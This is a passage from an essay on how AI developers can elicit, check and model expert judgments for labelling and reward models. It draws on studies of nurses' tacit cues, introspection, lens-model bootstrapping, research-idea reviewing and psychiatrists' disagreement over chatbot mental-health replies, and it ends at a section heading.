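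Textbooks already listed the common signs but did not separate early ones from late ones. The interviews showed how nurses combined them. One or two early signs in the gut make an experienced nurse suspicious, and she starts to watch for others. If she sees two or more early gut signs along with signs of infection, such as a change in the baby's colour or activity, she usually alerts a doctor or the nurse in charge. A late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, calls for immediate attention. Nurses also checked the baby's chart for other explanations of an unusual reading.

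One of the infection cues in Militello's framework is the "look of the baby". The phrase doesn't explain how the nurses judge that look, so part of their knowledge remained tacit after the interviews.

Militello did not test whether the framework helps anyone detect the disease. The nurses knew how each case had ended, and hindsight may have influenced which signs they remembered as important. To her surprise, she found few differences in strategy between 14 nurses with an average of ten years in neonatal intensive care and five with an average of two. She suggests that two years may be enough to learn the strategies. But the interviews may also have missed whatever the more experienced nurses do better, and we can't tell which explanation is right without data on outcomes.

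### When asking for reasons goes wrong

Interviewers have good reason to avoid just asking experts why they made a decision. In one study reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the rightmost pair about four times as often as the leftmost. They explained their choice by the quality of the fabric, and nobody mentioned the position of the stockings. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. They thought people explain their own choices mostly by applying general theories about why anyone would make them.

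Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report, and the dispute continues. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, wrote that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness studies, yet no experimental programme was building on it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that readers who take the stocking study as proof that introspection is untrustworthy are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to report.

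Nisbett and Wilson were less sceptical of self-reports than their reputation suggests. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* points out that they doubted people's accounts of *why* they act, but accepted that people know what they are attending to and what they currently perceive. This may explain why the interviews with Carlson and the nurses worked. Carlson showed where he looked, the nurses described what they had noticed at each point, and in both cases the researchers worked out how those observations led to a verdict.

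People can sometimes even report how they weigh considerations. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had participants make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed on nine attributes, such as size or quality of plot. Participants then stated how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these answers with the weights that best explained their choices. The correlation within each participant averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. When Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, their average guess was 0.44.

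Participants might have inferred their weights from their past choices rather than by introspection. To check this, Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer for estimating the weights accurately. The observers' estimates correlated with the fitted weights at about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, clearly less well than the participants' own reports did. Participants were worse at describing the rule they used to turn weights into a choice, such as whether they had considered only the most important attribute. Only 35–47% described it correctly, compared with 17% by chance.

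These results are the best recent evidence that people know what they base their choices on, but the task was much easier than an expert's. Morris and colleagues had already named the nine attributes and told participants in advance to pay attention to how they chose. Participants therefore did not have to find the attribute that mattered, which Biederman had failed to do for almost two decades.

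#### Reasons that change the verdict

Giving reasons can also make a judgment worse. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 college students rate strawberry jams that trained tasters had ranked for a consumer magazine. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam gave ratings that agreed less with the tasters' than those of students who only rated the jams. The correlation with the tasters was 0.55 for students who only rated the jams, according to Neuroscience Marketing's *Paralysis of Analysis*, and 0.11 for those who gave reasons, according to Culture Making's *thinking too much about strawberry jam*.

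Wilson and Schooler's second study asked 243 students to choose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than a control group's. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons draws attention to criteria that are easy to name but not the best ones, while rating many attributes makes the options seem more alike. Rating every attribute resembles filling in a rubric. But the people who gave reasons were students, and the experts served only as the standard of comparison. An expert with a trained vocabulary for jam might not be misled in the same way, but the study did not test this.

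Psychologists have found a related effect in memory for faces, which they call verbal overshadowing. *Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy* describes the original experiment by Schooler and Engstler-Schooler. Participants watched a 30-second video of a bank robbery, half of them described the robber, and all then tried to pick him out from photographs of eight faces. Those who had described him did worse. *No relationship between researcher impact and replication effect* reports that 23 laboratories repeated the experiment and their combined results confirmed the effect. *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses* found it again with new materials, in both age groups.

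Nearly all of this research used lineups that included the culprit, so a drop in correct identifications could mean that describing a face makes witnesses more cautious without impairing their memory. However, people who have described a face typically pick the wrong person more often, rather than saying that the culprit is absent, which is evidence against this explanation. *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship* also notes that describing a face sometimes improves recognition.

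The jam and face experiments suggest an easy precaution: developers collecting expert verdicts could record each verdict before asking for reasons. How much this matters for experts is unknown. A radiologist who has just described an image can look at it again, whereas a witness has to rely on a memory that the description may have distorted.

### Criteria inferred by a language model

An LLM can propose criteria by reading what experts did, without interviewing anyone. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried this with mathematics tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They used a dataset of chats in which a child in first to fifth grade makes a mistake. Each chat includes a novice tutor's original reply and a better one written later by an experienced teacher. The researchers gave 320 of these chats to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked it to extract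 the steps by which the teachers decided what to write. One result was a list of eight steps, including "Acknowledge the Student's Effort", "Ask Probing Questions" and "Encourage Re-attempt".

For comparison, they used steps that teachers had stated themselves, taken from the paper that introduced the dataset, *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Over several months, Wang and colleagues met weekly with two experienced teachers to discuss what the teachers had noticed in each chat, how they wanted to react and why. The resulting framework has three steps: identify the type of error, choose a strategy and decide what the strategy is for. Two other teachers confirmed that they could use it.

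Cho and colleagues tested the guidance in two studies. In the first, GPT-4o wrote replies to 122 new mistakes with each kind of guidance. In the second, 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics read one kind of guidance, or none, and each replied to five mistakes. The researchers preregistered the second study, meaning they published their plan in advance. GPT-4o scored all the replies from 0 to 10. The researchers averaged the scores for usefulness, caring and sounding human in the first study, and for only usefulness and caring in the second.

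| Guidance | GPT-4o's replies: gain over no guidance | Novices' replies: points below the teachers' |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Three steps stated by teachers | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Steps GPT-4o wrote without seeing any chats | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Three steps GPT-4o inferred from the chats | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Steps GPT-4o inferred from the chats, any number | 0.72 | −0.09 |

The inferred steps in the last row beat the teachers' stated steps by 0.25 points when GPT-4o wrote the replies and by 0.52 points when novices did. Both differences are statistically significant. Cho and colleagues interpret them as confirming Polanyi's view that experts know more than they can tell.

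#### A thin version of what the teachers said

The teachers' guidance was a poor sample of what teachers can put into words. It was a framework that lists seven types of error, eleven strategies and eleven intentions, without advice on when to choose each one. Wang and colleagues designed it for labelling decisions in particular chats, and their results show how much the choice matters. They had teachers compare each reply with the novice tutor's original on a scale from −2 to 2. GPT-4's replies averaged 0.51 without the framework, 0.83 when the model received an expert's choices for that chat, and 0.26 when it received randomly selected choices. The dataset contains the experts' choices for every chat, but Cho and colleagues gave their participants only the lists and an explanation of how two of the steps applied to three example replies. Every group with guidance got a similar explanation.

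The format also seems to matter. When GPT-4o had to compress what it inferred into three steps, those steps were not significantly better than the teachers' three steps in either study. Length alone cannot explain the longer list's advantage, because the steps GPT-4o wrote without seeing any chats were just as long and did no better than the teachers'. But the experiment did not compare the longer list with equally detailed advice from a teacher, and a fair test of whether a model can explain experts' judgment better than the experts can would need that comparison.

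#### What the scores measured

In the first study, GPT-4o inferred the steps, wrote the replies and scored them. Cho and colleagues compared its scores with eight experienced tutors' ratings of 40 replies. GPT-4o's scores correlated with the tutors' average at 0.87 for caring but only 0.62 for usefulness. The tutors' averages had a reliability of about 0.8 on both measures, so even a perfect scorer would have reached a correlation of only about 0.9. GPT-4o therefore recognised caring replies almost as well as possible, but it missed much of what tutors consider useful.

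The inferred steps did better than the teachers' steps mostly on caring, where they raised the score by 0.45 points in GPT-4o's replies and 0.82 points in the novices'. The differences in usefulness were not significant in either study. In the inferred list, the tutor begins by acknowledging the student's effort and ends with encouragement, and about 60% of replies written with it opened with a phrase such as "Great job" or "Good try". In the teachers' menu, encouragement is one of eleven strategies. Praising a child's effort is not hard to put into words, so knowing to do it looks like what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which better questions can bring out.

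Cho and colleagues also gave GPT-4o general tips on correcting students, taken from two college websites. With these tips, its replies scored about as well overall as with the inferred steps. The inferred steps did better on usefulness, by 0.40 and 0.60 points, which the researchers attribute to knowledge specific to teaching mathematics. That explanation fits poorly with the list they gave the novices, whose eight steps never mention mathematics. In a repeat of the experiment with access to all 420 chats set aside for this purpose, the inferred steps also beat the general tips overall.

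A more basic reason to doubt the scores is that GPT-4o, in the study by Cho and colleagues, scored the experts' replies only 0.04 points higher than its own unguided ones on a ten-point scale. Human raters in the study by Wang and colleagues clearly preferred the experts' replies, which averaged 1.02 compared with 0.51 for GPT-4 without guidance. The two studies used different models, different selections of chats and somewhat different definitions of usefulness, so the scores need not match. Still, a scorer that barely distinguishes the experts from an unguided model is poorly suited to measuring whether novices have caught up with the experts.

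Cho and colleagues got similar results when they used xAI's Grok for the scoring, and when they repeated the whole first study with two of Anthropic's Claude models. The results were therefore not due to a quirk of GPT-4o, but they could still reflect a preference that LLM judges share. Hossain and colleagues found that models from different developers often make the same mistakes. An older and weaker Claude model failed to infer any steps that improved its replies. Neither Cho and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues measured whether any child learned more.

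### Which criteria researchers recovered

| Judgment | Who worked out the criteria | What they recovered | How they tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex of day-old chicks | Two psychologists, after an expert showed them where to look | One contrast in shape | Novices judged pictures of chicks of known sex, with a control group |
| Infection in newborns | Interviewers, from nurses' accounts of past cases | Cues, some of them missing from the literature | Nurses at another hospital confirmed the cues |
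| Bowel disease in newborns | Interviewers, from nurses' accounts of past cases | How nurses combine known signs | No test on new cases |
| Replies to children's mistakes | GPT-4o, from teachers' replies | Eight general steps, two of them about encouragement | LLMs scored new replies, and eight tutors checked a sample of GPT-4o's scores |

In each case, someone other than the expert put into words part of how she judged, so criteria that an expert cannot state can sometimes still be stated. Researchers have also begun to search large sets of verdicts for criteria automatically. But only the chick-sexing experiment checked judgments made with the new criterion against a known right answer, and it used photographs. Confirmation by other nurses shows that nurses agree on the cues. To show that the cues work, researchers would need to compare how early nurses detect infections with and without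 them.

The recovered criteria also work best on ordinary cases. A minute's instruction was enough to sex the common types of chick, but the professionals needed years of practice with feedback to learn the rare ones. The nurses' "look of the baby" remained unexplained. A developer who replaced expert verdicts with the criteria recovered so far would lose the experts' judgment mainly on unusual cases, where a short rule is most likely to fail.

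## Expert judgments checked against what happened

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of about 20 studies in which professionals and simple statistical formulas had predicted the same outcomes. Most of the professionals were clinical psychologists, and the outcomes ranged from academic success to violence. The formulas used only some of the information the professionals had, but they were more accurate in almost every study. Kahneman and Klein, who describe Meehl's review, also report a larger one from 2000, in which Grove and colleagues collected 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63 of them, the professionals did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference.

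Kahneman and Klein think it would be wrong to conclude that the professionals were inept. Most of the outcomes were hard for anyone to predict, and the formulas were often wrong too, though less often than the professionals. The studies also found no clear case where professionals missed a strong cue that the formula used. The formulas had an advantage because statistical analysis can pick out weak cues that a person would hardly notice, and because a formula gives each cue the same weight every time.

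A developer who has experts' verdicts but no outcomes can gain only the second advantage, consistency, because finding weak cues requires data on what happened. Decades before anyone trained a reward model, psychologists worked out how much consistency alone helps.

### The lens model

Their tool was the lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. A judge cannot see the outcome she is predicting, so she relies on cues such as symptoms or test scores. Researchers take the cues for a set of cases and fit two weighted sums to them. One predicts the outcomes as well as possible, and the other predicts the judge's verdicts. The lens model equation then splits the judge's accuracy into parts:

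r_a = G · R_e · R_s + C · √(1 − R_e²) · √(1 − R_s²)

- r_a is the judge's *achievement*, the correlation between her verdicts and the outcomes. It measures validity.
- R_e is the *predictability* of the outcome, the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum that best predicts them.
- R_s is the judge's *consistency*, the correlation between her verdicts and the weighted sum that best predicts them. It falls below 1 if she wavers, but also if she uses the cues in a way that no weighted sum can capture.
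- G is *matching*, the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is 1 if the judge gives the cues the same relative weights as the best prediction of the outcome does.
- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained, meaning the part of the outcomes that the first sum misses and the part of the verdicts that the second misses.

A tacit skill would raise C if it is non-linear, for example if a doctor worries about a fever only when the patient also has a rash. C also rises if the judge uses a valid cue that the researchers left off their list. But a tacit skill may just be weighing the listed cues well without being able to state the weights. That would raise G, so a low C does not mean that a judge has no tacit knowledge.

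### A model of the judge can beat the judge

*Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) used the equation to test whether a statistical copy of an expert could be more accurate than the expert. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, seeing only each patient's scores on 11 scales of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Hospitals and clinics had diagnosed every patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. Clinicians believed that the difference lay in complex patterns across the scales. If they were right, a weighted sum of the scores would be a poor substitute for their judgment.

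For each clinician, Goldberg found the 11 weights that best predicted that clinician's ratings, without using the diagnoses. He then measured how well the clinician's ratings and the model's predictions each correlated with the diagnoses. The model was more accurate than the clinician for 25 of the 29 clinicians.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Least accurate clinician | 0.14 |
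| Typical clinician | 0.28 |
| Typical model of a clinician | 0.31 |
| Model of the pooled ratings | 0.33 |
| Pooled ratings of all 29 clinicians | 0.35 |
| Most accurate clinician | 0.39 |
| Most accurate model of a clinician | 0.43 |
| Best weighted sum, fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |

The lens model shows where the typical clinician gained and lost accuracy. On average, G was 0.68, R_e was 0.46, R_s was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The first part of the equation is therefore 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77 = 0.24, and the second is 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.05. Their sum, 0.29, differs slightly from the 0.28 in the table because the inputs are rounded averages over 29 people.

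A model of the clinician applies her weights with perfect consistency, so R_s becomes 1 and the second part disappears. Its accuracy is G · R_e = 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. Consistency adds 0.07, but the model loses the 0.05 that came from the clinician's non-linear skill or other valid information, which the weighted sum misses. Overall, the model is more accurate than the clinician by about 0.03.

A linear model of a person's judgments can be more accurate than the person even when the true rule is not linear. Goldberg describes an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson in which people learned to judge objects by size, shape and colour. The experimenters had made the value of each cue depend on the others. After training, one participant's judgments correlated with the right answers at 0.84, and a linear model of those judgments at 0.89.

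Goldberg's result also held for new patients. When he built the models from only 86 patients and tested them on the other 775, they still beat their clinicians in 72% of comparisons. However, the diagnoses were themselves judgments by other professionals. Goldberg marks only three of his seven patient groups as "uncontaminated", which in such research usually means that the people making the diagnosis had not relied on the test. In those three groups, the typical clinician's correlation was only 0.15 to 0.20, and the typical model did better in two of them.

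#### What a reward model inherits

A reward model is also a model of its judges, so it leaves out their random errors but keeps their systematic ones. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser, who warned in 1965 that a model of judges will give a cue the wrong weight if the judges share a misconception about it.

In Goldberg's data, the clinicians' wrong weights reduced accuracy more than their inconsistency did. Modelling the typical clinician raised the correlation from 0.28 to 0.31. Replacing the clinician's weights with the best ones would have raised it to 0.46, but finding those weights required the diagnoses. Pooling all 29 clinicians reached 0.35 without any diagnoses, because pooling averages out both random slips and biases that differ between clinicians. A model of the pool did slightly worse than the pool, which had already removed most of the inconsistency, but the model can rate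 new patients without asking 29 clinicians.

The comparison with reward models is not exact. A weighted sum of 11 scores cannot capture any non-linear skill in the experts' judgments, whereas a large neural network that reads the whole output can learn some of it, along with any non-linear bias. Developers also train other models to score highly with the reward model, which tends to find outputs that it wrongly rates highly, whereas nobody was trying to score highly with Goldberg's models.

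### How general the result is

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) gathered lens model results for 259 tasks from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgments. The judges' accuracy averaged 0.55, and the accuracy of the models of the judges averaged 0.64. That advantage of 0.09 is three times as large as Goldberg's, but most of the tasks were laboratory experiments with novices. In the 27 tasks with experts, the advantage was only 0.01, compared with 0.11 for novices.

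Experts also had a much higher C, at 0.17 compared with 0.03. With the averages for expert tasks, the second part of the equation contributes a modest 0.06 or so to a total of 0.48, but this almost cancels out what the experts lose by being inconsistent. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that expertise may let people use non-linear relationships that the model cannot capture. Alternatively, the experts may have used cues the researchers had not recorded. C was also higher in tasks where judges had to find or read the cues themselves instead of receiving them as numbers.

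Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, left out studies that gave judges feedback or a chance to learn, because laboratory tasks often come with training and most professional judgments do not. They kept 35 studies with 52 tasks, including forecasting hail, predicting bankruptcies and judging the severity of Hodgkin's disease from biopsy slides. By their count, the model was more accurate than the judge in 42 tasks, although in six of the 52 the difference rounds to zero. The model's average advantage was 0.07 overall, 0.03 over experts and 0.12 over novices.

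The difference between experts and novices is less certain than it looks. Kaufmann and Wittmann repeated the analysis on 44 of the tasks with corrections for measurement error and similar problems. The model's overall advantage grew to 0.23, and it was now larger for experts (0.22) than for novices (0.17). In this second analysis the advantage was larger for experts even before the corrections (0.13 compared with 0.02), so whether it is larger for experts or novices seems to depend on which tasks the researchers include and how they average them. Only one study in the collection compared experts and novices on the same tasks.

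In both reviews, a consistent copy of a judge is usually at least as accurate as the judge. For experts, the uncorrected gain in accuracy ranges from 0.01 to 0.13 depending on the analysis, so it is unclear how much more accurate an AI model could become than the experts it was trained to imitate through consistency alone. Much depends on how good the experts' judgment is, which varies enormously between fields.

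### When expert intuition deserves trust

Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were impressively good, while Kahneman's experiments had mostly found intuition to be flawed. They expected to disagree but found that they agreed on most points. Following the psychologist Herbert Simon, they treat skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back something from the expert's memory that supplies the answer. This kind of recognition needs two things.

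The first is a regular environment, in which cues have a stable relationship to what happens later. A burning building probably gives early signs that it is about to collapse. Public information about a company is unlikely to reveal where its share price will go, because the price already reflects it. A regular environment can still be uncertain, as in poker, where a good player loses many hands but makes bets that pay off over time. It must be possible in principle to specify the cues, but the expert need not know what they are.

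The second condition is a chance to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Chick sexers had both, since experts checked their verdicts during training. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that experience gives accurate feedback only if the task is predictable, so the second condition depends on the first.

Experts can even learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and his predictions came true because he did not wash his hands between patients and was spreading the disease.

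#### What kind of feedback works

Karelaia and Hogarth's results seem to conflict with the second condition. After allowing for other differences between the tasks, they found no evidence that telling people the outcome of each case improved their judgment. Explaining how the cues relate to the outcome did help. But people in these experiments had an average of only 103 practice trials, often on tasks where the outcome was partly random, so a judge could use the right rule and still get a wrong answer. Chick sexers, by contrast, had years of practice, and each bird's sex was a plain fact.

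Both findings suggest that developers may teach annotators little by showing them the correct answers to a hundred examples, and are likely to teach them more by explaining which features matter. When nobody can state those features, no quick training can replace a career with good feedback.

#### Confidence

Kahneman and Klein conclude that experts often cannot tell which of their own judgments to trust, because a sound intuition and a baseless one feel the same. People feel confident when their information fits together, even if it is flimsy or repetitive. For example, three glowing references from a candidate's friends may inspire more confidence than one mixed report from a former employer, even when the employer's report is better evidence.

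Weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists, however, typically refuse to judge matters outside their competence, according to Kahneman and Klein. These professions have standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. Klein also considers it a mark of real expertise to notice when a case fits no familiar pattern. So an expert's remark that a case looks strange may deserve more weight than her confidence in an ordinary one.

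#### Skill that is patchy within a profession

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers disagreed about expertise because they had studied different kinds of work. Those who studied decision-making had mostly looked at experts who predict human behaviour, while those who studied thinking had concentrated on stable subjects such as physics. According to Kahneman and Klein, his review sorted professions as follows:

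| Experts performed well | Experts performed poorly | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock judges, grain inspectors, soil judges | Clinical psychologists, psychiatrists | Nurses |
| Astronomers, physicists, mathematicians | Stockbrokers | Physicians |
| Chess masters, test pilots, photo interpreters | Court judges, intelligence analysts | Auditors |
| Accountants, insurance analysts | College admissions officers, personnel selectors | |

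The experts in the left-hand column mostly judge things that stay the same while they look at them, and those in the middle column mostly predict what people will do. The table describes what researchers had found by 1992, and some of these fields have since changed.

The third column may be the most useful one for AI developers. Kahneman and Klein believe most professions are like this, with skill in some tasks and little in others. Auditors can be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. A financial analyst may judge a company's commercial prospects well but have no skill in telling whether its shares are underpriced. She knows the company in both cases, so neither she nor an observer can easily tell where her skill ends.

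Job titles are therefore a weak basis for choosing annotators. A programmer learns within seconds whether her code runs, but may not learn for years whether it was easy to maintain, and may have changed jobs by then. If an AI developer asks her which of two programs is better, her answer will depend partly on whether she thinks each one runs, a judgment she has had thousands of chances to correct, and partly on how easy she thinks each would be to maintain, which she has hardly ever tested.

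### Questions to ask about a labelling task

The conditions turn into questions that a developer can put to experts before collecting their verdicts.

1. *Is there anything in the case from which a person could tell the answer?* If the cues are missing, experience cannot help. Annotators also need the cues they use at work, some of which a photograph may leave out, as it did for the chick sexers.
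2. *How often has the expert found out whether she was right, and how soon?* Years of experience count for little without this. Ten years of writing references may involve less feedback than a month of forecasting rain.
3. *Which outcomes does she never see?* An admissions officer finds out how the students she admitted got on, but not how the rejected ones would have done. She could reject many good applicants for years without noticing.
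4. *Has she had feedback on this exact question?* A doctor who diagnoses well may have had little feedback on whether a written explanation helps a worried patient.
5. *Can anyone check a sample of the verdicts against outcomes?* Even a small sample may reveal a large systematic error that no number of further verdicts would expose.

People often cannot answer the first question by reflection alone. When Philip Tetlock began his study of long-term political forecasts, nobody knew that the experts would do no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this failure to the environment, since large historical developments are too complex to forecast. That is plausible, but calling a field irregular whenever its experts fail would be circular. The experts might instead be missing cues that better feedback would have taught them. Telling these explanations apart requires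 data on outcomes, and preferably a formula or another group of experts that does better on the same cases.

### Research ideas before and after the experiment

Several of these questions have unfavorable answers when the task is evaluating research ideas. A reviewer rarely finds out what a rejected proposal would have achieved, and an accepted one may take years to show results. AI developers are particularly interested in these judgments because they want models that can propose and select research projects.

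Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, checked expert verdicts on ideas in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. In an earlier study, expert reviewers had scored ideas written by researchers and ideas generated by an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without knowing which were which. The new study recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave each an idea on a topic they had chosen, 19 from people and 24 from the AI. They spent an average of 103 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper on the results. Fifty-eight reviewers then scored the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from. These are the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10:

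| | People's ideas, before | People's ideas, after | AI's ideas, before | AI's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before the experiments, the AI's ideas scored significantly higher than people's ideas on all four measures. Afterwards, scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for people's ideas on all four. People's ideas then scored higher, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance.

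The reviewers' comments help explain the drop. Those who saw only the proposal often scored it on the assumption that the method would work. Those who saw the results could tell that the method barely improved on a simpler one, needed too much computing power or lacked a proper comparison. Some of the AI's proposals also included impressive studies that the researchers could not afford. Six included human evaluation of the outputs, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring. Leaving out these six ideas did not change the conclusions.

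Reviewers overrated the effectiveness of the AI's ideas by almost 1.9 points and that of people's ideas by less than 0.1. For a reward model, this difference matters more than the size of the error, because overrating every idea by the same amount would have left the ranking unchanged. A reward model trained on the early scores could learn to reward whatever made the AI's proposals attractive on paper. Adding more reviewers of the same kind would only have confirmed the mistake.

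Within each group, the early scores hardly predicted the later ones. The correlation for effectiveness was 0.17 among the AI's ideas and 0.02 among people's, and for the overall score it was −0.09 and 0.16 respectively. These figures are very uncertain, because with 24 ideas a correlation below about 0.4 could plausibly be due to chance. Disagreement between reviewers also weakens any correlation. If both sets of average scores had a reliability of 0.5, even a perfect relationship between the underlying qualities would appear as a correlation of only 0.5. The study therefore found no evidence that experts can rank research ideas, but it is too imprecise to show that they can't.

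The later scores are also expert verdicts, so they are not a pure outcome check. They come much closer to one than the early scores, because reviewers could read the results and inspect the code. Effectiveness is the most factual measure, because the review form asked whether the method had beaten established alternatives. Si and colleagues studied only ideas for new ways of prompting language models, and the AI system is now old. Newer systems may have better ideas, but that would not make reviewers better at predicting from a proposal whether an experiment will succeed.

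### Tasks without an outcome

Outcome checks can be expensive even where they are possible. Si and colleagues paid researchers $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and reviewers $50 per review, which comes to roughly $2,850 for each idea tested, excluding computing costs. Many of the tasks that developers care about can't be checked this way at any price, because no later event settles whether a poem was good or a piece of advice was wise, and people may disagree about what counts as a right answer.

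All of the evidence in this field therefore comes from tasks with known outcomes. Goldberg proposed his method for tasks without them, arguing that if models of judges do better than the judges where researchers can check, it is reasonable to expect the same where they cannot. This is fairly safe for random errors, since a tired expert is inconsistent in both kinds of task. It is much less safe to assume that experts' weights are equally good in both, because experts who never learn the outcomes have had nothing to correct their weights against.

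Without outcomes, a developer can still calculate R_s and how far experts agree, but not G, R_e or C. Those two measures may not identify the most accurate expert. Among Goldberg's clinicians, consistency was unrelated to accuracy. Models of clinicians who resembled the pooled judgment did about as well as the pool, while models of those who differed from it did either much better or much worse, and finding out which required checking them against the diagnoses.

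## Studies of how far experts agree

A developer can give several experts the same cases and see whether they agree, even when no outcome will ever show who was right. Jafari, Rust and colleagues did this in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) for chatbots that people turn to with mental health problems. Three certified psychiatrists scored 360 replies that four language models had written to messages invented by the researchers. The messages dealt with problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions, drug use and ADHD, and ranged from mild to severe and from vague to blunt.

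### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

Each psychiatrist scored every reply from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, using a rubric that described each score in words. Before scoring, they spent 90 minutes together discussing the scales and practising on other replies. They scored independently, without knowing which model had written which reply.

They agreed poorly on every factor. The ICC here is for absolute agreement, so steady differences in generosity lower it.

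| Factor | ICC for one psychiatrist | Lowest and highest average score |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 2.13 and 3.82 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 3.96 and 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 3.94 and 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 3.78 and 4.28 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 2.94 and 4.19 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 3.69 and 4.42 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 3.51 and 4.20 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.54 and 3.94 |

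A common guideline calls anything below 0.40 poor. Averaging all three psychiatrists raised the figures only to between 0.22 and 0.56.

Jafari and colleagues emphasise that the three psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, where a bad reply could be fatal. Their scores for replies about suicidal thoughts differed from their mean by 0.60 points on average, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. They disagreed just as much about replies on hallucinations, and the gap between suicide and ADHD is small, though statistically significant. But seven of the ten most disputed replies concerned suicide or self-harm.

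Many of the differences between raters were consistent. For example, on the "boundaries" factor, which covers whether a reply makes clear what a chatbot can and cannot do, Rater A's average was 1.69 points higher than Rater C's. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A gave a 4.

In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Rater A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone. Rater B cared most about whether the person would keep talking and seek help, and Rater C about whether the reply suited the person's culture. For boundaries, Rater C gave high marks only if the chatbot explicitly said it was an AI and not a professional, while Rater A was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled, not measurement error,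 and that averaging the scores produces a compromise that matches none of the psychiatrists' views.

### Is the disagreement principled?

The gap on boundaries is too steady for carelessness to explain, but a vague rubric might explain it. A reply needs a "clear role statement" to earn a 4, and it gets a 2 if it has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. The rubric has no score for a reply that has no disclaimer but doesn't overstep. Rater C's strict rule is close to the printed wording, so the largest disagreement in the study may be partly about how literally to read an instruction, and one more sentence in the rubric might have removed much of it.

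The evidence that Rater C had a coherent outlook is weaker than it looks. Jafari and colleagues base this claim on Rater C seeing the most harm and the least therapeutic value in the replies. But Rater C's harm scores averaged 4.73 and 4.78 on a scale where 5 means no foreseeable harm. Unless Rater C used the scale backwards, Rater C considered the replies safer than the other raters did.

The researchers also report a Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, of −0.203 for boundaries. They interpret this as one psychiatrist scoring high when the others scored low. However, alpha can also be negative simply because some raters give higher scores overall. If three raters each gave every reply the same score, but each used a different score, alpha would be about −0.5, even though no rater had ranked any reply above another.

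On other factors, little of the disagreement comes from some psychiatrists scoring consistently higher than others. Their averages for active listening were within 0.4 points of each other, yet the ICC was only 0.295, so they disagreed mostly about particular replies. Those disagreements could reflect considered opinions or random slips, and the data cannot separate the two because nobody scored a reply twice. A low ICC can also mean that the cases hardly differ. Most replies scored close to the safe end of the harm scales, which left little real variation for the psychiatrists to agree on.

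Because only one psychiatrist represented each outlook, the study also cannot separate an outlook from a personal habit. It shows that three qualified people with a shared rubric can differ widely and consistently, and on boundaries they probably did apply different standards. It does not show that differing principles caused most of the disagreement. It also cannot show whose standard is better for patients, because it did not check outcomes. Jafari and colleagues call the result an existence proof and ask for replication with other experts.

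### Pathologists and conference reviewers

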